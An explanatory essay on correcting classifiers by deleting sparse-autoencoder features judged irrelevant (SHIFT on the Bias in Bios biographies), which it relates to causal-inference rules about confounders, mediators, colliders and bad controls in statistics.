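# How mistaken causal assumptions enter human judgments about which model features are irrelevant

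## How people edit a model by deleting the features they call irrelevant

Feature deletion is a method of correcting a machine-learning model by hand. A person, called the overseer, inspects the model's features, which are quantities inside it that respond to recognisable properties of the input, and switches off those they decide should have no influence on the answer. A second model sometimes takes the overseer's place. Calling a feature irrelevant involves causal assumptions as well as a description of what the feature responds to. The overseer assumes that this property has nothing to do with the right answer, and that switching the feature off will end the model's dependence on the property and leave the rest of its computation intact. Overseers can go wrong in much the same ways as statisticians, who make a similar assumption whenever they choose which variables to hold fixed in an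 analysis, and who have learned that sensible-looking choices can make an estimate worse.

### Two signals and one label

The method addresses the problem of classifiers that rely on the wrong features. Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, and every professor in its training data is a man and every nurse a woman. Words about the job and gendered pronouns both predict the label perfectly, and nothing in the labels favours one over the other. The classifier may end up relying mostly on gender, in which case it will fail on male nurses and female professors. The job is the intended signal, the property its makers want the classifier to use. Gender is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the label in the training data but not reliably where people will use the classifier.

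Most remedies start from extra labelled examples in which the intended and unintended signals disagree (a batch of male nurses, say) and then reweight the data or retrain on it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set out to do without such examples, because sometimes there are none. If all the scans of sick patients come from one hospital and all the scans of healthy patients come from another, no scan in the collection separates the illness from the hospital. The researchers also had in mind a more distant case, a language model trained on human approval. There, "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may predict the reward equally well, and then no training label distinguishes them. In their view, a signal is a problem if nobody intended the model to use it, however well it predicts. This view relies heavily on somebody's judgement of what belongs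 to the task.

### Features and their effects

An overseer needs something legible to judge. Single neurons rarely qualify, since one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder gets round this. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder gives

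$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature responds to the current input, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as $\mathbf{x}$ has dimensions, and people can name many of them. The error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ accounted for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and an overseer can neither interpret it nor switch off individual parts of it.

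Deletion, which the technical literature calls ablation, fixes a feature at zero or at its average so that it no longer varies with the input. To find out which features are worth an overseer's time, Marks and colleagues score each one by how much its deletion would change the output. Let $m$ be a number computed from the model's output and $a$ the activation of one feature. The indirect effect of $a$ on an input $x$ is

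$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a=0)$ means that the experimenter sets $a$ to zero and lets the rest of the computation run on from there. (A more general form compares two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and gives $a$ the value it takes on the second while the model processes the first.) For a classifier $C$ with correct label $y$, $m$ can be the loss, $-\log C(y \mid x)$. With invented numbers: if the classifier gives a nurse's biography a 90 per cent probability of "nurse", and only 60 per cent once the experimenter deletes the feature for female pronouns, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.51 and the feature's effect is 0.41.

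Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate these effects from gradients. The fastest estimate multiplies the slope of $m$ with respect to $a$ by the change in $a$. It works well for most features but understates effects in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues took the slope at ten points between the actual value and zero.

Even an accurately computed score measures only how much a feature influences the model's answer. On the training biographies, a feature for female pronouns and a feature for hospital wards can both lower the loss, and both will then rank high. Judging whether either influence is legitimate requires knowledge of the world outside the training data, so the method leaves that judgment to a human overseer.

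### SHIFT on the biographies

Marks and colleagues built SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) from these parts. The procedure has four steps: find the features with the largest effects, have a person judge whether each is relevant to the task, delete those judged irrelevant, and then, optionally, refit, meaning retrain the model or only its last layer on the same data. FIND, a 2020 system for debugging text classifiers, already let people disable features, but autoencoders supplied much finer ones.

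The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by occupation and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, and this selection created the gender cue. The test set held equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, tiny even in 2024.

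Scoring left 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages from a large text corpus that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability changed most when they deleted it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. They never used labelled biographies of male nurses. They then refitted the last layer on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses as before.

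The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced test set for Pythia-70M and for a larger model added to the experiment later. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| | Pythia-70M: profession | Worst group | Gender | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Worst group | Gender |
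|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 | 81.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| SHIFT with refitting | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 52.4 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 50.6 |

The original Pythia classifier mostly detected gender. It got 61.9 per cent of professions right overall and 24.4 per cent in its worst group, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Deleting the 55 features raised those figures to 88.5 and 76.0. Refitting the last layer then raised them to 93.1 and 89.0, close to the 93.0 and 91.9 of the oracle, a classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on the balanced data with the true labels. The refitting result is more surprising, because the last layer was again trained on data in which gender predicts the label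 perfectly, yet the bias did not return. Deletion had evidently left too little gender information for the layer to use.

Neurons did not work as a substitute. The researchers could interpret essentially none of them and gave up on judging them. Even when neurons were selected automatically using gender labels, the model's accuracy on profession was only 75.5 per cent, and 41.5 per cent in the worst group. The neurons that mattered most for gender also helped it predict profession.

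The final version of the paper, published at ICLR in 2025, keeps the Pythia results for SHIFT and adds results for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The overseers judged 43 of 46 features in that model irrelevant. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran the test on the larger Gemma-2-9B. SHIFT scored 77.1 per cent on profession and 67.9 per cent in the worst group before refitting, and 96.0 and 90.3 per cent afterwards.

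In these runs, refitting accounted for a larger share of the gain in profession accuracy as the models grew. On Pythia, deletion alone produced 26.6 of the 31.2 points gained by the whole procedure. On Gemma-2-2B it produced about 8 of 27, and on Gemma-2-9B about 6 of 25. Gender accuracy still fell close to 50 in every case, so the deletions removed the bias. They also disrupted whatever the last layer had been using to recognise professions, and refitting repaired that. An overseer who checks accuracy right after deleting features may therefore conclude that she deleted the wrong ones. If she checks only after refitting, she cannot see how much damage the deletions did.

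Yin and colleagues mainly wanted a faster method. They replaced the search for influential features with a sparse linear regression of the label on the features of a single layer. On the 9-billion-parameter model this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT's search, and the final accuracy was slightly better. Neither time includes the time a person spends reading features, and both methods still need a person to pick out the gender-related ones. Their comparison also included concept bottleneck probing, in which the classifier's only inputs are scores for how closely a text matches each concept in a list. It did much worse than SHIFT on Pythia, but on Gemma-2-9B it reached 94.7 per cent accuracy, and 91.5 per cent in the worst group. The worst-group figure was slightly higher than that of SHIFT with refitting.

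### People against an automatic choice

Marks and colleagues compared the human judgements with a "feature skyline", for which they deleted the 55 features, out of those they had found, with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set. Ranking the features this way required gender labels, which the overseers never had. Even so, on Pythia the two selections tied at 88.5 per cent accuracy for profession, and the human selection did better in the worst group, at 76.0 per cent against 62.9. In the early version of the paper, Marks and colleagues conclude that the judgements were highly informative. In the final version, they call the human selection optimal or close to it.

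The comparison does not support that stronger claim. The skyline ranks features by how much they contribute to telling men from women, whereas the best set to delete is the one that leaves the classifier most accurate about professions across all four groups. A feature that matters a lot for gender can also matter for profession. The ranking also scores features one at a time, so it misses any that matter only in combination, and it stops at 55 only because the overseers did. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) ran the same kind of automatic selection on the same task with anything from 1 to 200 deleted features, treating the number as a setting to tune. The overseers' 13-point lead in the worst group is enough to show that the skyline is not an upper limit. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the skyline beats the overseers by 80.8 to 76.0.

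The overseers and the ranking also had less room to disagree than the comparison suggests. Two sets of 55 features drawn from the same 67 must share at least 43, and two sets of 43 drawn from the same 46 must share at least 40. The paper does not include this calculation, but its counts imply that at most 12 of the overseers' deletions on Pythia, and at most 3 on Gemma, could have differed from the ranking's. If so, swapping three features or fewer lowered the Gemma overseers' accuracy by nearly five points before refitting. In the final version, a control that deleted the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect, with profession accuracy at 61.8 per cent on Pythia. It must have drawn from all the autoencoders' features, though, because deleting 55 of the 67 most influential ones could hardly have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. A more informative control would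 delete 55 of the 67 at random, or simply all 67.

People who could read the features but had no labels chose a set that did about as well as one chosen by a ranking that used labels. The experiment scored only the set as a whole, not each of the 55 judgments, so some of those judgments may have been wrong without much effect on the score.

### Was the task too easy?

A handful of words carry most of the gender information in these biographies. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting features only at the embedding, where the model first turns each word into a vector, gave 86 per cent accuracy, against 88 per cent for deletions throughout the model. Critics of the experiment later replicated this with the original 55 features. Deleting only the 10 embedding features gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and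 72.3 per cent for the worst-performing group. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84 per cent overall and 58.5 per cent for the worst-performing group.

The critics then tried a method without autoencoders. They removed pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, which doesn't require a dictionary of thousands of features, and trained an ordinary linear probe on layer 1 of Pythia. It scored 93.7 per cent, with 89.2 in the worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with refitting. Their probe on layer 4, where the original classifier sat, scored only 86.5, so the method's performance depends somewhat on the layer.

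The critics say this is a flaw in the dataset as a test bed and doesn't make SHIFT a bad method, which seems right. But it limits what the experiment can show about human judgement. Anyone who understands the task can decide that a pronoun is irrelevant to whether somebody is a nurse, without any particular insight into causes. The biographies show that people can recognise gender features when they see them, but they offer little evidence about how an overseer would judge a feature whose role is open to doubt. The critics suggest better tests that come closer to that situation, namely detecting deception or finding the features that lead a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training) to score flattery above correctness.

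### Harder tasks since then

Karvonen and colleagues had already widened the test somewhat by adding architects versus journalists, and Amazon reviews in which product category and sentiment were correlated. They also replaced the human overseer with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the passages that activated each feature and rated how closely the feature related to each concept. The researchers adjusted its instructions against 60 examples they had labelled themselves. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. It usually erred by missing a relation that was there.

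In that work, the biased classifiers on Gemma-2-2B picked up mainly profession, and gender only weakly, so the researchers reversed the task and deleted profession features to improve the classification of gender. The same nursing feature that had been signal for classifying profession became a nuisance.

An automated version of the test became a standard benchmark for autoencoders, called Spurious Correlation Removal. It picks the features to delete by their association with the unwanted attribute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the benchmark on artificial data whose true features were known, using 35 trained autoencoders and one perfect one. With the usual ten deletions, the benchmark ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 deletions, its scores were negatively correlated with true quality (rank correlation −0.64). Chanin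 advises people to stop using it. The audit weakens claims of progress that rest on the automated score, but it does not cover the version of SHIFT in which a person reads the features.

Deleting irrelevant features is harder to test on images than on biographies, because a background can't be removed from a photograph as easily as a pronoun from a sentence. In April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used pictures of skin lesions in which half of the benign cases, and almost none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured bandage. They deleted the 1 per cent of autoencoder features that correlated most strongly with the bandage. With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages rose from 33.5 to 74.9 per cent for one standard image model, ResNet50, but only from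 38.6 to 52.8 per cent for another, AlexNet. On a second dataset, of birds against misleading backgrounds, AlexNet's accuracy on its worst group rose from 20.2 to 41.2 per cent, while retraining the last layer on the same labelled images, with no deletion, gave 58.4 per cent. The gains are real, but they come from outside SHIFT's original setting, because the method needs to know which images contain the unwanted cue and selects features by correlation, whereas in SHIFT a person chooses them.

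In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) found a feature in an image model that responded to towers, both in churches and in old column-shaped petrol pumps. When Flovik suppressed it by editing the model's weights, accuracy fell on petrol pumps but was largely unaffected on churches, apparently because the model had many other ways to recognise a church. A person going by the feature's name alone would probably have expected the edit to hurt accuracy on churches, so this small case hints at how people might misjudge what a deletion will affect.

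In two papers from 2026, human judgment enters at a different stage. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to read unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task, each with code to test for it. The researchers then edit the texts to see whether the classifier's answer changes. This shows whether a pattern influences the classifier, but whether the pattern is legitimate still depends on the initial guess about what the task requires. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for the unwanted signal in how further training changes a model's weights, without labels or a list of suspected patterns. The method is guaranteed to give a correct answer only under certain assumptions, including that the correlation is not a natural one. When those assumptions don't hold, the paper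 recommends computing the main directions of change anyway, inspecting them, and having someone who knows the domain judge whether they are worth removing.

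## Causal graphs and the problem of bad controls

An overseer who deletes a feature for female pronouns is making assumptions about how gender, occupation and the wording of a biography influence one another. Statisticians represent such assumptions with causal graphs, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. They use the graphs to decide which variables to hold fixed in an analysis. The rules for this are exact, and some of them contradict what most people would guess.

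### Common causes, chains and common effects

Two variables can be associated without either directly causing the other, because both are connected to a third. In a causal graph, the arrows connecting the three variables can be arranged in three ways, and *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives everyday examples of each.

People buy more ice cream and commit more violent crime on hot days. Temperature is a common cause of both, or a confounder (ice cream ← temperature → crime), so ice cream sales predict crime even though neither affects the other. The association disappears if we compare only days with the same temperature.

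In a chain, one variable affects another through a third, called a mediator. For example, a school's funding affects its pupils' average test score, which affects how many of them get into college (funding → score → admissions). If funding affects admissions only through the score, it doesn't predict admissions among schools with the same average score. Holding the score fixed removes the association, just as holding temperature fixed did, but here the association was a real effect of funding, and the comparison hides it.

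By contrast, holding a common effect, or collider, fixed can create an association between its causes. Suppose a college gives scholarships for either musical talent or very high grades, and the two are unrelated in the general population (talent → scholarship ← grades). A scholarship holder with no musical talent must have very high grades, so talent and grades are negatively associated among scholarship holders.

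To see the size of the effect, suppose we toss two fair coins and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. Before we know whether the bell rang, each coin has a probability of 1/2 of showing heads, whatever the other one shows. Once we hear it ring, three equally likely outcomes remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them, so the probability rises to 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin shows heads, it falls back to 1/2. Now suppose we don't hear the bell and rely on a witness who always reports a ring when there is one, but also reports one half the time when the bell is silent. Given a report of a ring, the probability of heads on the first coin is 4/7, and it again falls to 1/2 if the second coin shows heads. Holding fixed something that a collider influences, such as the report, therefore has a similar but weaker effect than holding fixed the collider itself, which here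 is the bell.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell think this surprises people because they associate dependence with causation. They expect two things to go together only if one causes the other or a third thing causes both.

In a larger graph, many paths may connect two variables. A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if it contains either a common cause on the path or the middle variable of a chain on it. $Z$ also blocks the path if the path has a collider and $Z$ contains neither that collider nor anything the collider influences. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given $Z$.

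### The back-door criterion

Suppose an analyst wants to know what a treatment $X$ does to an outcome $Y$, and has only records of what happened. The association between them mixes the effect of $X$ with whatever arrives along back-door paths, which are the paths that start with an arrow pointing into $X$. A set of variables $Z$ meets the back-door criterion if it contains nothing that $X$ influences and blocks every back-door path between $X$ and $Y$. In symbols,

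$$Z \cap \mathrm{De}(X) = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad (X \perp Y \mid Z)\ \text{in}\ G_{\underline{X}}$$

where $\mathrm{De}(X)$ is the set of variables downstream of $X$, and $G_{\underline{X}}$ is the graph without the arrows that leave $X$. When both conditions hold, the analyst can work out the result of an intervention from records alone:

$$P(Y=y \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

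This is the adjustment formula. It takes the relation between $X$ and $Y$ within each level of $Z$ and averages over the levels, weighting each by its share of the whole population.

The same textbook's chapter *The Effects of Interventions* applies the formula to 700 patients, 357 of them men. Among men, 93 per cent recovered with the drug and 87 per cent without it; among women, 73 per cent recovered with it and 69 per cent without. Yet in the pooled figures, 78 per cent of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 83 per cent of those who did not, because women took it more often and recovered less often. Gender is a common cause of taking the drug and of recovering. Adjusting for it gives recovery rates of 83.2 per cent with the drug and 78.2 per cent without, a benefit of five percentage points.

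If the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the trial instead of gender, the arrow between it and treatment reverses, because the drug affects blood pressure, which in turn affects recovery. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove part of the drug's effect, so the pooled comparison is the right one. Either graph could have produced the same table of these three variables, so the analyst can't use the table to choose between them. The analyst has to know that a drug can change a patient's blood pressure but not their gender.

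### College, occupation and wages

A bad control is a variable whose inclusion makes the estimate of an effect worse. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke illustrate the problem with the effect of a college degree on wages. Occupation is a bad control in this case because a degree helps people get white-collar jobs. Comparing graduates and non-graduates within one occupation, such as white-collar work, is therefore biased even if a lottery decides who goes to college. Controlling for occupation can look sensible because it is closely correlated with both education and pay.

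With invented numbers, suppose half the population is able and earns 60,000 a year while the other half earns 40,000, and a degree changes nobody's wage. Every graduate gets a white-collar job. Without a degree, only the able do. White-collar graduates then earn 50,000 on average and white-collar non-graduates 60,000, so a degree appears to cost its holder 10,000 a year. Write $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ for a person's wage with and without a degree, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ for whether the person would have a white-collar job in each case. The comparison within white-collar work then equals

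$$\underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid W_1=1]}_{\text{effect of the degree}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid W_1=1] - E[Y_0 \mid W_0=1]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

In the example the effect is zero and the selection bias is 50,000 minus 60,000.

Occupation is both a mediator here, since a degree may raise pay by way of the job, and a collider, since the degree and ability both influence it. In Angrist and Pischke's data on American men, adding occupation to the regression lowers the estimated gain from a year of schooling from about 9 per cent to about 7. They say the decline is hard to interpret, and the graph shows why, since blocking a real effect and opening a false path can both lower the estimate.

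They advise that variables fixed before the treatment are generally good controls, while variables the treatment may have changed are suspect. But a suspect control can still be of some use. An analyst who lacks a measure of early ability might control for a test taken after schooling ended. If schooling raises the score, the estimated return to schooling comes out too low, while leaving ability out altogether probably makes it too high. The true return then lies between the two estimates.

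### What each kind of control does

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) replaces advice about timing with 18 small graphs. The table summarizes the main types. All relations in it are linear and all variables are scaled to have a variance of one, so each arrow has a single strength: $a$ for $X \to Y$, $p$ for the arrow between $Z$ and $X$, and $q$ for the arrow between $Z$ and $Y$. $U$ is a hidden variable whose two arrows have strengths $u$ and $v$. Every row except the mediator's also includes the arrow $X \to Y$. The last two columns give the coefficient on $X$ in a regression of $Y$.

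| Type of variable $Z$ | Arrows | True effect of $X$ | $Z$ left out | $Z$ included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$ | $a$ | $a + pq$ | $a$ |
| Mediator | $X \to Z \to Y$ | $pq$ | $pq$ | $0$ |
| Collider | $X \to Z \leftarrow U \to Y$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a - \frac{puv}{1-p^2}$ |
| Effect of the outcome | $Y \to Z$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a\,\frac{1-q^2}{1-a^2q^2}$ |
| Bias amplifier | $Z \to X \leftarrow U \to Y$ | $a$ | $a + uv$ | $a + \frac{uv}{1-p^2}$ |
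| Cause of $Y$ only | $Z \to Y$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$, usually more precise |
| Cause of $X$ only | $Z \to X$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$, usually less precise |

A control can remove bias without being a common cause. In one example from *The Effects of Interventions*, social status, which the study did not record, affects both a patient's weight and the choice to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. Weight does not influence who takes the drug, but it lies on the only back-door path, so adjusting for weight alone removes the bias.

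Whether it is wrong to control for a mediator depends on the question. An analyst who wants the total effect of college on wages must not control for occupation. An analyst who wants only the direct effect, the part that does not run through occupation, has a reason to control for it, but must rule out hidden causes that occupation and wages share, such as ability, because these would bias the estimate. Controlling for a variable that the mediator influences partly blocks the effect.

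Collider bias explains some well-known puzzles, such as why, among infants of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked do better than the others. Controlling for an effect of the outcome causes a similar problem, and an analyst can do it without noticing by using whatever records exist. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of men's average height, which fell in nineteenth-century Britain and America while childhood nutrition improved. Some of the height data come from army records. Taller men may have had better prospects in civilian life. In that case shorter men enlisted more often, and studying only soldiers means controlling for enlistment, which is an effect of height.

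Bias amplification is harder to see. Suppose a lottery hands out free college places and is connected to wages only through college, while ability, which nobody measured, raises both college attendance and wages. Estimates of college's effect on wages are then already too high. Controlling for the lottery result makes them worse, because it removes variation in college attendance that had nothing to do with ability. If the arrow from the lottery to college has a strength of 0.8, the bias grows by a factor of $1/(1-0.64)$, or about 2.8. The analyst can instead use the lottery as an instrument, a source of random variation for estimating the effect with a different formula.

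The last two rows of the table concern only the precision of the estimate. Including a variable that affects only the outcome usually makes the estimate more precise, because the variable explains some of the variation in the outcome. A variable that affects only the treatment makes the estimate less precise, since controlling for it removes variation in the treatment that the estimate needs.

### Two unsafe rules of thumb

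Cinelli and colleagues show that coming before the treatment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a variable to be a good control. The college lottery comes before college, yet controlling for it amplifies bias. A variable that precedes the treatment can also be a collider between two hidden causes, in which case controlling for it creates M-bias. Controlling for a variable that the treatment affects, but that has no further link to the outcome, causes no bias and only loses some precision. If the sample was selected, controlling for such a variable can even help by blocking the path that the selection opened.

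Angrist and Pischke have accepted part of this. A reader wrote to the blog of their textbook, Mostly Harmless Econometrics, that their discussion might lead students to think extra controls are harmful only if the treatment affects them. They replied "Point taken!" and said they hoped to fix it in the next edition.

Choosing a control because it correlates with both the treatment and the outcome is no safer. Common causes, mediators and colliders all normally correlate with both, but whether to control for a variable depends on which of these it is. An overseer who sees that a feature correlates with both the label and the intended signal has the same problem. Several causal graphs are compatible with those correlations, and the overseer must use knowledge of the subject to choose between them.

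Whether a variable is a good control can depend on the other controls, so there is no fixed list of good and bad variables. *The Effects of Interventions* has a graph in which a collider is also a common cause of treatment and outcome. Every valid set of controls must include the collider and at least one other variable to block the path that controlling for the collider opens. A feature editor who judges features one at a time may therefore not end up with a good set.

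### Conditioning, intervening and leaving out

"Removing the influence of ice cream sales" could describe three different procedures. An analyst can condition on sales by looking only at days with low sales. Those days are cooler, so they have less crime. A mayor can intervene by closing the shops. Sales then no longer depend on the temperature, and crime stays the same. Or a forecaster who predicts crime from both temperature and sales can drop the sales column and refit the model, which may change the weight on temperature but doesn't affect anything in the city.

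Researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models have mixed these up. SHAP, a widely used software package, scores a feature by how a fitted model's prediction changes when the user drops that feature. But a fitted model still needs some value in the feature's place. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observed confusion over which distribution that value should come from. For a model $f(x,z)$ with $z$ dropped, the candidates are

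$$E_Z[f(x,Z)] \quad\text{and}\quad E[f(x,Z)\mid X=x]$$

The unconditional average on the left draws $Z$ from the whole population, and the conditional average on the right draws it only from cases that share the same $x$. Janzing and colleagues argue that dropping a feature is an intervention and that the unconditional average is therefore correct, contrary to SHAP's theoretical justification.

Suppose a classifier predicts occupation from gender alone, in a population where nearly all nurses are women, and we drop gender from a biography that mentions hospital wards. The unconditional average gives the same answer for this biography as for any other, which is right because the classifier does not use the word "wards". The conditional average fills in the gender typical of people whose biographies mention wards, so its answer is close to "nurse", as though the classifier had used the word.

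### What deletion corresponds to

Janzing and colleagues discuss explanations of a model, and Cinelli and colleagues discuss regressions. Applying their distinctions to feature deletion is an inference from the definitions. It works best if we treat the intended signal as the treatment, the label as the outcome, and the other features as possible controls.

Deleting a feature $Z$ without refitting is an intervention inside the model. The weights are still those learned with $Z$ present, so the other features keep the values in the table's "$Z$ included" column. If the model has learned the true averages, $f(x,z) = E[Y \mid x,z]$, then averaging $f(x,z)$ over the marginal distribution of $Z$ gives the adjustment formula with $Z$ as the control. In a linear model, fixing $Z$ at its average gives the same result, and fixing it at zero changes the result only by a constant.

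Deletion with refitting resembles leaving the variable out of the regression. The conditional average of $f$ is $E[Y \mid x]$, which is the best prediction without $z$ and the target of refitting. The weights change to those in the "$Z$ left out" column, and the remaining features act as the controls. The overseers who refitted the Pythia classifier had in effect chosen the 12 influential features they kept as controls.

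A model that predicts wages from schooling and ability shows the difference. Suppose the true weights are 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation between schooling and ability is 0.5, and the model has learned all three values correctly. An overseer then deletes ability. The table gives the mean squared error in the original population and in one where schooling and ability are unrelated.

| Model | Weight on schooling | Error, same population | Error, changed population |
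|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Ability deleted | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ability deleted, then refitted | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

If the deleted feature is a confounder such as ability, refitting the model recovers some accuracy by letting schooling stand in for ability (omitted-variable bias), but it reduces accuracy when schooling no longer tracks ability. If the deleted feature is a mediator or a collider, the weight on the intended signal is wrong because it was learned with that feature present, and refitting corrects it. An overseer therefore needs the same causal knowledge to decide whether to refit as to decide whether to delete.

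The correspondence is loose in places. A language model has no single coefficient for the intended signal. When only the last layer is refitted, its inputs still depend on many features and on the autoencoder's error term, so part of a deleted signal may still reach it. The theory of interventions also assumes that setting a variable has no side effects, but fixing a feature at zero can give later layers inputs that were rare in training.

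The biographies of male professors and female nurses pose a more basic problem. The adjustment formula requires the frequency of the label "nurse" among men with a nurse's job description, and the training set contains no such men. The overseers' judgment about gender had to substitute for the missing cases.

### When the comparison matters

The theory of controls aims at an unbiased estimate of an effect, while the usual aim of a classifier is accuracy. These aims can call for opposite choices. Occupation is a bad control for the effect of college and an excellent predictor of wages. In general, if $S$ is a set of features, $Z$ an additional one and $\ell$ any measure of loss, then

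$$\min_g E[\ell(Y, g(S,Z))] \le \min_h E[\ell(Y, h(S))]$$

because a predictor that has access to $Z$ can always ignore it. With unlimited data from an unchanged population, an extra feature never lowers the best achievable accuracy, whatever its place in the causal graph. With limited data it can, but through overfitting, which has nothing to do with bad controls. An overseer who only wants accuracy on more data of the same kind therefore has little use for causal graphs.

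*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compares an unconstrained model with one whose structure respects the causal relations. The unconstrained model had lower error on data like its training data, but higher error once the correlations among the features changed. The wage example follows the same pattern, although the paper's result comes from one constructed case.

An experiment with human judgments gave a smaller benefit. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) studied text classifiers, replacing with noise the words that people had not marked as reasons for the label. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent on familiar data and rose by 1.5 per cent on data from elsewhere. In another comparison, it fell by 6.2 per cent on familiar data and by 2.3 to 5.5 per cent elsewhere. People had evidently passed over words that carried useful information,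 some of which still held in the new setting. The loss of accuracy from removing what looks irrelevant is easy to measure on familiar data, but the benefit elsewhere depends on which relations change.

Causal structure also matters, even in an unchanged population, when the target is causal. A hospital that uses a model to choose between treatments needs to know what a drug does, and a model that attributes part of the drug's effect to the patient's later blood pressure will mislead the hospital. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally null if setting it to different values by intervention never changes the distribution of the outcome, and distinguishes this from being useless for prediction. By that definition, every word in a biography is null with respect to the person's occupation, because rewriting the text doesn't change the person's job. This is true of both "ward" and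 "she", so an overseer who keeps one and deletes the other must be relying on something besides the word's effect on the label, such as a belief about which association will last.

Finally, a law or policy may bar the use of a feature even if it predicts well. An employer who may not use gender to screen applicants could delete it and refit the model, but words correlated with gender may then take on its weight. If gender acts as a common cause, it is better to keep it in the model during training and fix it at its average afterwards, which leaves the other weights unchanged but loses some accuracy. This requires training examples that don't follow the correlation between gender and occupation, and the biographies had none.

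## What it means to call a feature irrelevant

An employer who bars gender from hiring decisions may call a gender feature irrelevant even though it predicts occupation well. A sociologist who called it irrelevant would probably mean that gender doesn't affect which jobs people take, which is false. "Irrelevant" can express at least four different claims about a feature, and an overseer may have good evidence for one of them but delete the feature on the basis of another.

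### Four claims about a biography classifier

An overseer who calls a feature irrelevant may mean that the property it represents and the label do not causally affect each other in the world. She may mean that the model does not need the feature to compute the intended signal. She may mean that the feature's association with the label will not hold in new settings. Or she may mean that the model ought not to use the feature, however well it predicts.

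A classifier that tells nurses from professors might be trained on biographies from one country. One of its features responds to first names such as Rupert, which wealthy families favour. Wealth also helps people become professors, so the name and the job have a common cause, but neither affects the other, except through prejudice. The association will probably still last for decades. Another feature responds to the letters "RN", for registered nurse. People put these letters after their names because they are nurses, and nobody minds if the classifier uses them, but the association doesn't hold in countries where nurses use different letters.

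A third feature responds to female pronouns. Gender influences which jobs people enter, and most nurses are women in nearly every country, so the association is causal and durable. The model may also need pronouns to work out whose job a sentence describes, as in "When he retired from nursing, she was already a professor." An employer still has good reason to forbid the model from using pronouns as evidence of gender.

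| Feature responds to | No causal link | Model can do without it | Association will not last | Ought not to be used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names such as Rupert | True | True | False | True in hiring |
| The letters "RN" | False | True | True abroad | False |
| Female pronouns | False | False | False | True in hiring |

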